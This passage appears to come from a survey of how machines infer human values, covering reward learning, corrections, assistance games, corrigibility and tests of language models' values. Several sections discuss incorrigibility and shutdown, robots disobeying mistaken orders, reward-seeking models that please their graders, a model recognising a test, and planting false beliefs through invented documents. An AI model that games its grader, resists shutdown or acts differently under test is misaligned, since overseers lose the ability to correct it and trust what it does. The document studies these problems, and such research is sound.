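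Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It contained less angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have favoured tweets that agreed with users' existing opinions. A user who asks for less hostility may be expressing a considered judgement. If she asks never to see good arguments against her own side, it is less clear that a website would serve her well by hiding them.

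### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A person judging an outcome can only judge what she thinks happened. Suppose a woman rates two cleaning robots from photographs of her living room. The first robot puts nearly all the toys back in their boxes but leaves two on the floor. She would value this result at 8 if she knew everything. The second robot pushes all the toys under the sofa, which she would value at 2. But the room looks spotless in the second photograph, and she values a spotless room at 10, so she prefers the second robot.

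A robot trained on ratings of this kind would learn to hide the mess. Even a robot that doesn't hide the mess could learn to waste time on appearances, for example by leaving the toy boxes open so the camera can see inside.

As with Tony's choice of pizzeria, the learner has to know what the woman believed before it can interpret her rating. If she learned that half of all spotless photographs were of rooms with hidden mess, she would value one at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and prefer the first robot. Showing her the whole room would be better still, but showing a rater everything is often impossible when the work is long or technical.

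### What people compare when they compare two clips

Even an evaluator who sees everything may not be answering the question that the learner has in mind. Researchers often show people two short clips of a machine at work and ask which is better. To turn the answers into a reward function, they usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip in which the machine collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to how well the machine acted. They measure this by regret, which for a clip without any element of chance is

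regret = V*(start) − [reward during the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the most the machine could still earn from that point.

In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it when the clip ends. Another car starts out heading for the wall and escapes with a scrape. To put numbers on this, let a crash cost 100 and a scrape 5:

| | Reward during the clip | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
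|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car that escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would presumably prefer the second car, as the regret model predicts. The usual assumption implies that they would prefer the first, because it has lost nothing so far.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who first learned to play a game about a delivery van. The regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for a coin toss (prediction errors of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers well. With enough comparisons, both models led to nearly perfect driving, but with few comparisons the regret model did so more often.

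The usual assumption can also fail badly with unlimited data. Suppose a van loses 1 for every step it takes to reach its destination. If a learner mistakenly adds 2 to the reward for every step, two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so its predictions of which one people prefer don't change. But the van now earns 1 for every step and gets the most reward by never arriving. Under the regret model, this mistake would change the predictions, because arriving would count as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the right set of optimal policies.

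That proof assumes that people compare by regret, which requires them to recognise a good decision. A beginner watching chess often can't. People may also judge by the result, even when it came from luck. If they watch one clip of a man who buys a winning lottery ticket and another of a man who keeps his money, some will prefer the first because he got rich and others the second because he was prudent. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Researchers should therefore tell them whether to judge the decision or the result.

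### Corrections of a robot

Some methods for training robots treat a correction as a demonstration of what the robot should have done. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that people's corrections are often worse than this assumes. Eight people who knew how to operate robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks and took over when they thought it necessary. For each action a person took, the researchers divided the number of steps the arm would still need by the number it would need after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16, and 30% of the interventions left the arm further from success than before.

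Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person. Some apparent errors may also reflect different plans, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. The researchers judged the actions against a program trained only to finish the task, so a slow and careful correction would count as poor.

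People usually intervened after the robot had made little progress for a while, and a single bad action was a poor predictor of intervention. A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for one based on bad actions. Both models raised many false alarms, with only 18% and 11% of their predictions correct, respectively. An observer who assumes that the robot's last action prompted an intervention will therefore often be wrong.

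Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints. Their algorithm gives the robot a bonus for corrected actions, which encourages it to try them, but the robot still learns from the task whether they work. The algorithm gives no bonus for the moments before each correction, because that would reward the failures that made people step in. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 trials, while the best rival method never succeeded.

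Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also avoid assuming that corrections are optimal. They turn each correction into a set of comparisons. The corrected path should be better than the path the robot was about to take, even if a third path would have been better than both. They also learn from the robot's behaviour before the correction, and tried assuming either that it got steadily worse until the person stepped in or that it improved to a peak and then got worse.

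They tested these assumptions on 876 corrections by 120 people, who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. One test was to infer where the person wanted the object, and the other was to predict how soon she would intervene. Their results while choosing a model were:

| Comparisons used | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the time of intervention |
|---|---|---|
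| Corrected path against planned path, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected path against planned path, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and decline before the correction | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The way people corrected the robot was most useful for inferring the goal, and the timing of their corrections was most useful for predicting the next intervention. A model that used both did well on both tests, including with people who were not in its training data. The goal test was easier than it may sound because the model was trained on examples labelled with their goals. Every recording in the intervention test ended in a correction, so the model had to predict only when people would step in, not whether they would. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the inferred values to train a robot.

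### What serves a value and how much it counts

Two people who choose different routes to work may disagree about which one is greener, or agree about that and care about it to different degrees. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn these two things separately:

1. Experts compare routes on one value at a time, and say by how much one route serves it better. A program uses their answers to score every route on that value.
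2. The program watches each person's choices and finds the weights on the values that best explain them.

In their example, a short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about speed. She would take the city route only if she gave efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. These weights depend on the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them without changing her values.

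The first step uses judgements because choices show which route serves a value best but not how the other routes compare. The observer needs that comparison if the best route closes or if he wants to combine the value with other values.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. It reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but did not always recover the weight they gave to each value. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two thirds to efficiency, but the method estimated 15%, 41% and 45%. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. The difference would matter if the driver bought an electric car, or if someone wanted to know whether she cared about the environment.

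Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues extend the idea to groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each person says which of two courses of action serves a given value better, and which she prefers overall. The researchers assume that people nearly agree on what serves each value, and their program sorts people into clusters that weigh the values differently. In a simulated fire, 15 firefighters had five different ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The program usually found four clusters, and it predicted 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences, compared with 92% for an earlier method. In a harder simulation with 14 sets of weights, it predicted 91%.

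The separation works only if people mean roughly the same thing by a value. Some think an arrangement is fair when people get back what they put in, and others think it is fair when everyone does the same amount of work. An observer who applies the first meaning to everybody may conclude that someone who holds the second cares little about fairness. The first method also assumes that people choose in line with their own values. A man who cares about sustainability but always leaves home late will look like someone who cares mainly about speed.

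### Principles for judging and principles for deciding

An observer who has collected enough judgements may want to turn them into a principle that a machine can follow. In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) prove that a machine can follow a principle in every case and still make decisions that violate it.

They describe a decision by the situation, the rule the decider used and the outcome. A rule specifies an outcome for every possible situation, including those that never arise. Their main example is about voting. In it, a committee adopts the principle that if one candidate would beat each of the others head to head, it should use Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, and otherwise it should use Borda's rule, which gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. A machine can always work out who should win,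 but it does so with a third rule, Black's rule, which picks the Copeland winner when one candidate beats all the others and the Borda winner when none does. If a member checks a case where the machine picked the Borda winner, they will find that it did not use Borda's rule, because with different votes it would have picked someone other than the Borda winner.

The proof uses a smaller case, which we can imagine as a manager's principle for granting leave. The principle requires each decision to come from a rule of always saying yes in quiet weeks, and from a rule of always saying no in busy weeks. To give the right answer every week, the manager must say yes in quiet weeks and no in busy ones. But a manager who does this is following neither rule, so every decision breaks the principle.

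The paradox needs a principle that requires different procedures in different circumstances. People do sometimes care about procedure in this way, though a sensible committee would probably say that it only wanted the Borda winner to win. The paradox cannot arise for a principle like that, which depends only on the situation and the outcome, or for one that depends only on the rule. A related result of Abramowitz and Mattei is more troubling for anyone who learns from examples. A record of situations and outcomes, however long, cannot show whether people wanted a particular outcome or a particular procedure. The observer has to ask them or find out how they reached their decisions.

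### When to trust choices and when to trust statements

People's choices are usually a better guide than their stated judgements to what they will do next in similar circumstances, as with the house painter's tax returns. Choices also deserve more weight when the person knows her options and bears the consequences of her own mistakes, and when the question invites a flattering answer. For example, commuters can say they would take a slower route to save fuel without giving up any time.

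Statements are better than choices as evidence of considered judgements and norms. They deserve more weight when the person acted on impulse, had few options or was reacting to something designed to provoke her, as Twitter users may have been. A statement is more convincing if it goes against the speaker's interests. The painter gains nothing by admitting that evasion is wrong, so his admission is stronger evidence than the same opinion from someone with no cash income.

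A person's judgements and choices can agree and still be wrong, because the same mistake can affect both. A painter who thinks that cash from private households is exempt from tax will leave it off his return and sincerely say that he declares everything he should.

When a person's choices and statements conflict, the observer can sometimes test the statement by offering a new choice. Suppose a Twitter user says she dislikes angry tweets but replies to every one she sees. Twitter could offer her a setting that hides them for a month. If she turns it on and renews it when the month is over, the observer has good reason to believe her.

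## Choosing what a learner should assume

Someone who acts on another person's behalf often has to decide before he knows what she wants. Until he has better evidence, he needs a default assumption about how her conduct relates to her aims. The usual default is that people do what they value, but if he assumes this, he will mistake her errors for preferences and miss the rules she breaks. Several other defaults are available, and they can lead to different decisions from the same evidence.

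Suppose a helper has to order lunch for a woman he has seen at the canteen only once, when she took cake. He thinks she may want cake, want to give it up, or not care. The value to her of each order is:

| | Wants cake | Wants to give it up | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| No cake | −5 | 5 | 0 |

### Probabilities for aims and errors together

The helper could give a prior probability to every combination of planner and reward function, then update it on what he sees:

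P(p, R | behaviour) ∝ P(p, R) × P(behaviour | p, R).

Say his prior odds are 5 to 5 to 2 that she wants cake, wants to give it up, or is indifferent. If she wants cake, she takes it. If she wants to give it up, she takes it only if she is impulsive, and he puts the chance of that at 80%. If she is indifferent, she takes it half the time. Seeing her take cake therefore multiplies the odds by 1, 0.8 and 0.5, which leaves 5 to 4 to 1, or probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Cake then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 1, and no cake has −0.5.

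This method makes the helper state his assumptions, and it lets him use outside evidence, such as research on how often dieters give in. Its weakness is that her behaviour may never correct a bad prior. If he had put the chance of impulsiveness at 20%, the odds would be 5 to 1 to 1, and cake would be worth 5.7. Watching her eat cake at a hundred more lunches would rule out indifference. But if impulsive people always take cake, it would not change the odds between wanting cake and wanting to give it up, which would stay at 5 to 4 with one prior and 5 to 1 with the other. Armstrong and Mindermann put the general point in a formula. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

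P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners, so it has no value until somebody supplies P(p).

### Treating every signal as a choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides acting on it themselves. They give instructions, push a robot's arm aside or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a machine interpret all of these signals as choices that are roughly rational. For each signal, the designer specifies which options the person had and what the machine would have done in response to each one. The probability that she gives signal c is then

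P(c | r) = exp(η r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(η r(ψ(c′))),

where ψ(c) is the machine behaviour that c leads to, and the sum runs over all the signals c′ she could have given.

For example, a woman switches off a cleaning robot that is about to cross a rug, when she could have let it cross. With η = 1, she would switch it off 95% of the time if crossing were worse than stopping by 3, and 5% of the time if it were better by 3. Her action multiplies the odds that crossing is worse rather than better by about 20. Instructions work similarly. A robot could obey "do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay still.

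Since all the signals have the same kind of formula, a machine can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of feedback to request. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

The main danger is that the robot is wrong about what the person could have done. If the woman was out of the room when the robot crossed the rug, but the robot thinks she could have switched it off, it will interpret her inaction as approval. Multiplying the probabilities of several signals also assumes that the signals are independent given the reward, but a bad mood may lead the woman to complain, push the robot away and switch it off. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

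### Assistance games

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her may act differently in order to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, which it updates as she acts. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot aims for her to have coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

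In one example, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by giving up 0.02 to send a clearer signal. An observer who assumed that she was making what she liked best would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5.

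Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steered a robot around a grid before it continued alone. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that earned the most reward.

The case for this default is that it gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because both tell it more about what it is trying to achieve. However, the person and the machine need to interpret each other correctly. They could follow the best pair of policies if they agreed on their signals beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the person's policy.

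*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how misreading can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks and have stacked two so far. The "wide" shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot thinks there is only a 20% chance of that.

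She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone, when she would always put the block there if she wanted the wide shape and half the time if she wanted the tall one. Her move doubles the odds of the wide shape but only raises its probability to 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape. If the robot's initial probability for the tall shape is above two thirds, she cannot get the wide one.

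A robot that expects her to teach can avoid this. A block on top could only mean "tall", so the robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block there, and that a block at the side must mean "wide". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning leads to the best possible result in games where each aim has its own signal and signalling does not lower the payoff. They also assume that the person is almost perfectly rational. Someone who puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot would signal "wide" without intending to.

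Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that does not require the person to be rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistant that is uncertain about both a person's tastes and the random errors in her judgement, although the assistant and the person must both know how likely each taste and error is. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant and the person play over many rounds, and the assistant sees her actions and the resulting rewards but never her preferences.

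### When asking is worth the cost

The helper at the canteen could simply ask the woman what she wants. Suppose the interruption costs 1. If he can rely on her answer and follows it, asking is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 6,

compared with 1 for ordering cake straight away.

People's answers are not always reliable. If hers is wrong with probability e, following it is worth 10 − 15e on average if she wants cake and 5 − 15e if she wants to give it up. Asking is then worth

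0.5 × (10 − 15e) + 0.4 × (5 − 15e) − 1 = 6 − 13.5e.

When 20% of answers are wrong, this comes to 3.3. Asking is better than ordering cake only if fewer than about 37% are wrong. Between 37% and 44%, her answer would still improve the decision, but too little to justify asking her.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this kind of calculation into an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant lists what the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This differs from asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most. The helper could ask the woman whether she cares about cake at all, but he would order cake either way, so the answer would be useless.

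Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on household tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models that reasoned without the assistant's calculation generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. They seem to have used the extra effort to compose an answer to a request they had not understood. The researchers have not yet tested the assistant with real users.

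The helper's choice also depends on whether the person can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the woman could send the cake back, which would reduce the value of the outcome by 2. If she always did so when she wanted to give it up, ordering cake would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 6.2, slightly more than asking. But if she struggles to resist cake, she may eat it once it is in front of her. A helper who suspects that she acts on impulse should therefore ask before the cake arrives.

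A learner with many unknowns also has to choose its questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directs a robot's questions at the task features the robot is unsure about, and has the robot tell the person what to pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, this choice of questions improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method. In a study with people, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward, and using both helped more.

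### Choosing the least bad action

A helper who distrusts his probabilities can ignore them and compare the worst results instead. He would not order cake, because the worst result of ordering it is −10 and the worst result of not ordering it is −5. Alternatively, he can compare regrets. Ordering cake has a regret of 15 if she wants to give it up, and so does leaving it out if she wants it. Tossing a coin reduces the largest expected regret to 7.5, half of 15, in line with the theorem by Everitt and colleagues about helpers who cannot rule out any reward function. Asking her would reduce it to 1, the penalty for asking, if her answer were reliable.

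With this default, one wrong probability cannot lead to disaster. It works best when the observer has already excluded most reward functions, for example by limiting how large the demonstrators' errors can be. In the two-courier example, the motorway could be anywhere from 0.125 worse to 0.2 better than the back road. A new courier who always took the motorway would lose at most 0.125 per trip. If she took it on 62% of trips, she would lose at most 0.077 per trip on average.

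Its main fault is excessive caution, because it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. If there were a 99% chance that the woman wanted cake and a 1% chance that she wanted to give it up, a helper who compared worst results would still not order cake, although ordering it would be worth 9.8 on average and not ordering it −4.9. The guarantee also fails if the true reward function is outside the set, which can happen if one of the limits Kim and colleagues rely on is too strict.

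### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The other defaults have the same weakness. The helper asks because he thinks the woman may want to give up cake. If he gives this probability g, a reliable answer improves on ordering cake by 15g − 1, so he stops asking when g falls below about 7%. If he assumed that people never act on impulse, seeing her take cake would reduce g to zero. He would then order cake without asking, which would be wrong if she had been trying to give it up.

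Telling him would not help either. The only hypotheses he has left are that she wants cake and that she is indifferent, and under both, ordering cake is at least as good as not ordering it. If she says "no cake, please", he will conclude that she misspoke or does not care. He is still unsure which hypothesis is right, but that gives him no reason to listen to her.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, using a robot that takes orders from a fallible person. A robot with a correct model can serve the person better by inferring her preferences from her orders than by obeying every order. They prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. But a robot whose model omits something she cares about becomes overconfident and obeys less than it should. For example, a woman tells a robot to take the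 second longest of three routes through her house because the other two pass a sleeping baby. If the robot's model includes only distance, the route she chose is not the best one under a preference for either shorter or longer routes, so the robot takes another route and wakes the baby.

Adding irrelevant features to a robot's model of a person's preferences makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues suggest erring towards a more complex model. They also suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot that acts on the preferences that make the person's orders most probable should nearly always obey her first order. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should defer to her.

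*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a similar objection to relying on uncertainty to keep machines under control. A machine that learns values has a reason to obey an instruction to shut down if the instruction is evidence about which actions are good. Carey describes cases in which programmers' errors in the reward model remove this reason. He would prefer shutdown to depend on something easier to check, such as one small verified module, instead of the whole prior and reward model. This is sensible, because the faults that make shutdown necessary may also stop the machine from obeying the instruction.

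Making the learner more uncertain is only a partial solution. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much uncertainty about the reward makes a system perform worse, so designers have to balance performance against confidence that they can shut it down. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a machine can be uncertain which utility function a person has and still assume that she has one. The woman at the canteen may not have made up her mind about cake, and how the helper asks could influence her decision.

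### Norms for the machine's role

All the defaults so far concern how to infer what someone wants, not whether a machine should help her get it. A car could correctly infer that its owner wants to roll through stop signs, but doing so would also put other people at risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the machine should follow norms for its role that the people it affects could accept. In their account, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what a person prefers. It leaves hard choices to her, lets her values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others for her.

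A lunch assistant's norms might require it to ask when a request is unclear, and forbid it to sell a customer cake by exploiting her impulses. The second rule would matter if the canteen owned the assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models in roughly this way. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether each answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

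Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give copyright as one example. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. A designer who adds up users' preferences would build it, but one who looks for rules that nobody could reasonably reject might give copyright holders a veto. The researchers also think that a limited set of rules is easier to negotiate, and easier for a machine to learn, than everybody's preferences.

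People may disagree about which norms a machine should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine can follow norms people would agree to if they negotiated, and that when its actions hardly affect anyone else, each person can have a machine that serves their own goals. This works for choosing lunch, but it is less convincing for driving a car, because pedestrians and drivers may want different rules and somebody has to infer what they would agree to. That inference can go wrong in the same ways as an inference about preferences, and it may favour whoever makes it. Real negotiation would help, provided that pedestrians took part.

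Norms also leave gaps. A helper who follows the rule that assistants must respect their users' wishes still has to infer or ask whether this woman wants cake. The machine can use the other defaults to fill these gaps, as long as it stays within the norms.

### Matching the default to the situation

| Mistakes likely? | Violations likely? | Judgements available? | Stakes | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
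| No | No | Either | Low | Treat signals as partly rational choices, and check which options the person had |
| Yes | No | Yes | Low | Act first if she can easily correct the result, and otherwise ask when the answer is worth its cost |
| Yes | No | Yes | High | Ask before acting, as in an assistance game, and defer to her if her orders do not fit the model |
| Yes | No | No | Low | Use a joint distribution over aims and errors, with outside evidence for the prior |
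| Yes | No | No | High | Choose the action that does least badly across all the values not yet ruled out |
| Either | Yes | Yes | Either | Follow norms for the role that affected people accept, and infer preferences only within them |
| Either | Yes | No | High | Follow the law and established safety rules, and put off anything irreversible until people can be consulted |

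## Testing an inferred value

A default gives a learner only a starting point. Once it has inferred what an agent values, someone should test the conclusion before relying on it. The three tests below run from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| Some stable ranking fits the agent's choices | The agent acts as if it had stable values, but these could be almost any values |
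| The inferred value predicts choices in situations where rival explanations predict something else | The inferred value is more probable than those rivals |
| The agent's behaviour changes as expected when someone changes its beliefs about what would serve the value | The value, or something closely tied to it, influences what the agent does |

All three are less conclusive for an agent that can tell when someone is testing it.

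### Consistent choices

Economists test whether choices are consistent with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends Samuelson's weak axiom to chains of choices. If a shopper's purchases reveal that she prefers A to B and B to C, she should not buy C when A would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits a finite set of purchases if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

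Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the axiom to the moral choices of 39 language models. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives. Each model first answered freely, then had to choose in each of 160 further rounds from a menu of 100 sets of answers that all used up the same "budget". In some rounds, raising one answer by a point meant lowering the others by two points in total.

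Seror gave each model a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that its choices never contradicted each other. A score of 0.4 means that the contradictions disappear only if we ignore every rejected answer that would have cost more than 40% of the budget. He compared these scores with those of 1,000 simulated respondents who picked at random from the same menus. Seven models scored higher than 95% of the random respondents, and two of them scored higher than 99%.

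If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed the 95% test by luck. That seven passed is fairly good evidence that some were not answering at random, but one or two of the seven may have passed by luck. The best score was only 0.417. Seror points out that a menu of 100 might not include a model's preferred answer, which could force it into contradictions. Easier tests give much higher scores. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an earlier study of budget decisions, which involved only two goods and relatively few budgets.

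Passing the test shows that a model's choices have some structure, but not which values produced it. Seror's estimates of the seven models' ideal answers were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. He interprets this as a neutral moral stance, but random choices would probably also produce estimates near the middle, so noise could explain much of the apparent neutrality. One small model, Llama 3.2-1b, answered 0 to all five questions when it could choose freely, yet its estimated ideal answers ranged from 2.2 to 2.8.

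The structure may not even come from the moral content. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing, which makes 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model faced 12 sets of 21 questions. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles fitted all the model's choices. Chance does not explain this, since a single ranking would fit random choices in only about one set in 400. But the models followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

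When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two wrongs in each question, the ranking or the pattern of contradictions changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with one order and as the second least bad with the other. Order alone can create a ranking. If a model always picks whichever wrong comes first, and the questions always list physical harm before disloyalty and both before disrespect, its choices will fit a ranking with no contradictions, which reverses when the order is swapped.

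Averaging over all 12 sets hid this instability and made four of the five models appear to share a moral hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from their individual sets, so they would be a poor guide to how these models answer any particular question. Averaging can still be a fair way to cancel a known bias. Wasson and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering, and reasoning might have made their answers more stable.

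Even perfect consistency wouldn't show whether an agent's values are good, because a cruel judge can be as consistent as a kind one. Inconsistency is weak evidence that an agent has no stable values, because someone who keeps giving in to temptation may act inconsistently while wanting the same thing throughout.

### Predictions that separate rival explanations

Besides preference and impulse, there is a third possible explanation of why the woman at the canteen usually takes cake. She may prefer salad but wrongly think that the canteen's salad is a day old. The three explanations predict different choices only in certain situations:

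| Explanation | At the counter | Ordering a day ahead | At the counter, after learning that the salad is fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers cake | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| She acts on impulse | Cake | Salad | Cake |
| She thinks the salad is old | Cake | Cake | Salad |

If all three explanations make cake equally likely at the counter, observing more lunches there cannot help distinguish them. A close fit is even weaker evidence if the observer adjusted an explanation until it matched the record.

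Advance orders are more useful. Suppose someone who acts on impulse orders salad ahead 80% of the time, and someone who prefers cake does so 20% of the time. Each advance order for salad then multiplies the odds of impulse over a preference for cake by 4, and three orders multiply them by 64. The observer should write down these percentages before he sees the orders, because afterwards he could explain almost any order. He may also have missed an explanation. For example, if a colleague collects the orders, the woman may choose salad to impress that colleague.

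*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known failure of this kind in machine learning. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. No number of successes on the original levels could reveal this, but moving the coin would.

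An experimenter who can choose the conditions should pick those in which the remaining explanations predict the most different behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies how to do this when only some environments are available. Observing the agent in all of them would reveal everything they can show about the reward function, but observation can take substantial resources, so the aim is to rule out as many reward functions as possible with a few experiments.

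Researchers have begun to judge explanations of language models in the same way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected responses, proposes causes for them, and tests those causes by editing the prompts. An explanation does well if it helps predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt.

Passing such a test favours an explanation only over rivals that predicted a different result. The degenerate explanations pass every such test because they fit everything an agent would ever do.

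### Changing what an agent believes

If someone told Tony and Vincent that Pizza Vesuvio was open, Tony would start eating there and Vincent would not. The new belief would not change either man's aims, but it would reveal how their aims differ. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research used this idea to test language models.

Researchers wanted to know whether a model tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. They call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that wants to do what they intend.

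To test an inferred value, the researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated a false claim about someone's preferences as true. The documents described what each party wanted, but not how any model behaved. The researchers did not simply tell the model in its prompt that the grader wanted something different, because models can recognise this as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

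Changing a single belief gave ambiguous results. A model that starts using double quotation marks in code after learning that the grader likes them may have assumed that users like them too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law favoured a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must want it too.

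The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured

gap = (rate of double marks in the first copy) − (rate of double marks in the second copy).

If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with only a preference for double marks would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that favours users over the grader would have a negative gap.

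To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap favoured the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but they could not have relied on it without already knowing which party the version was trained to please.

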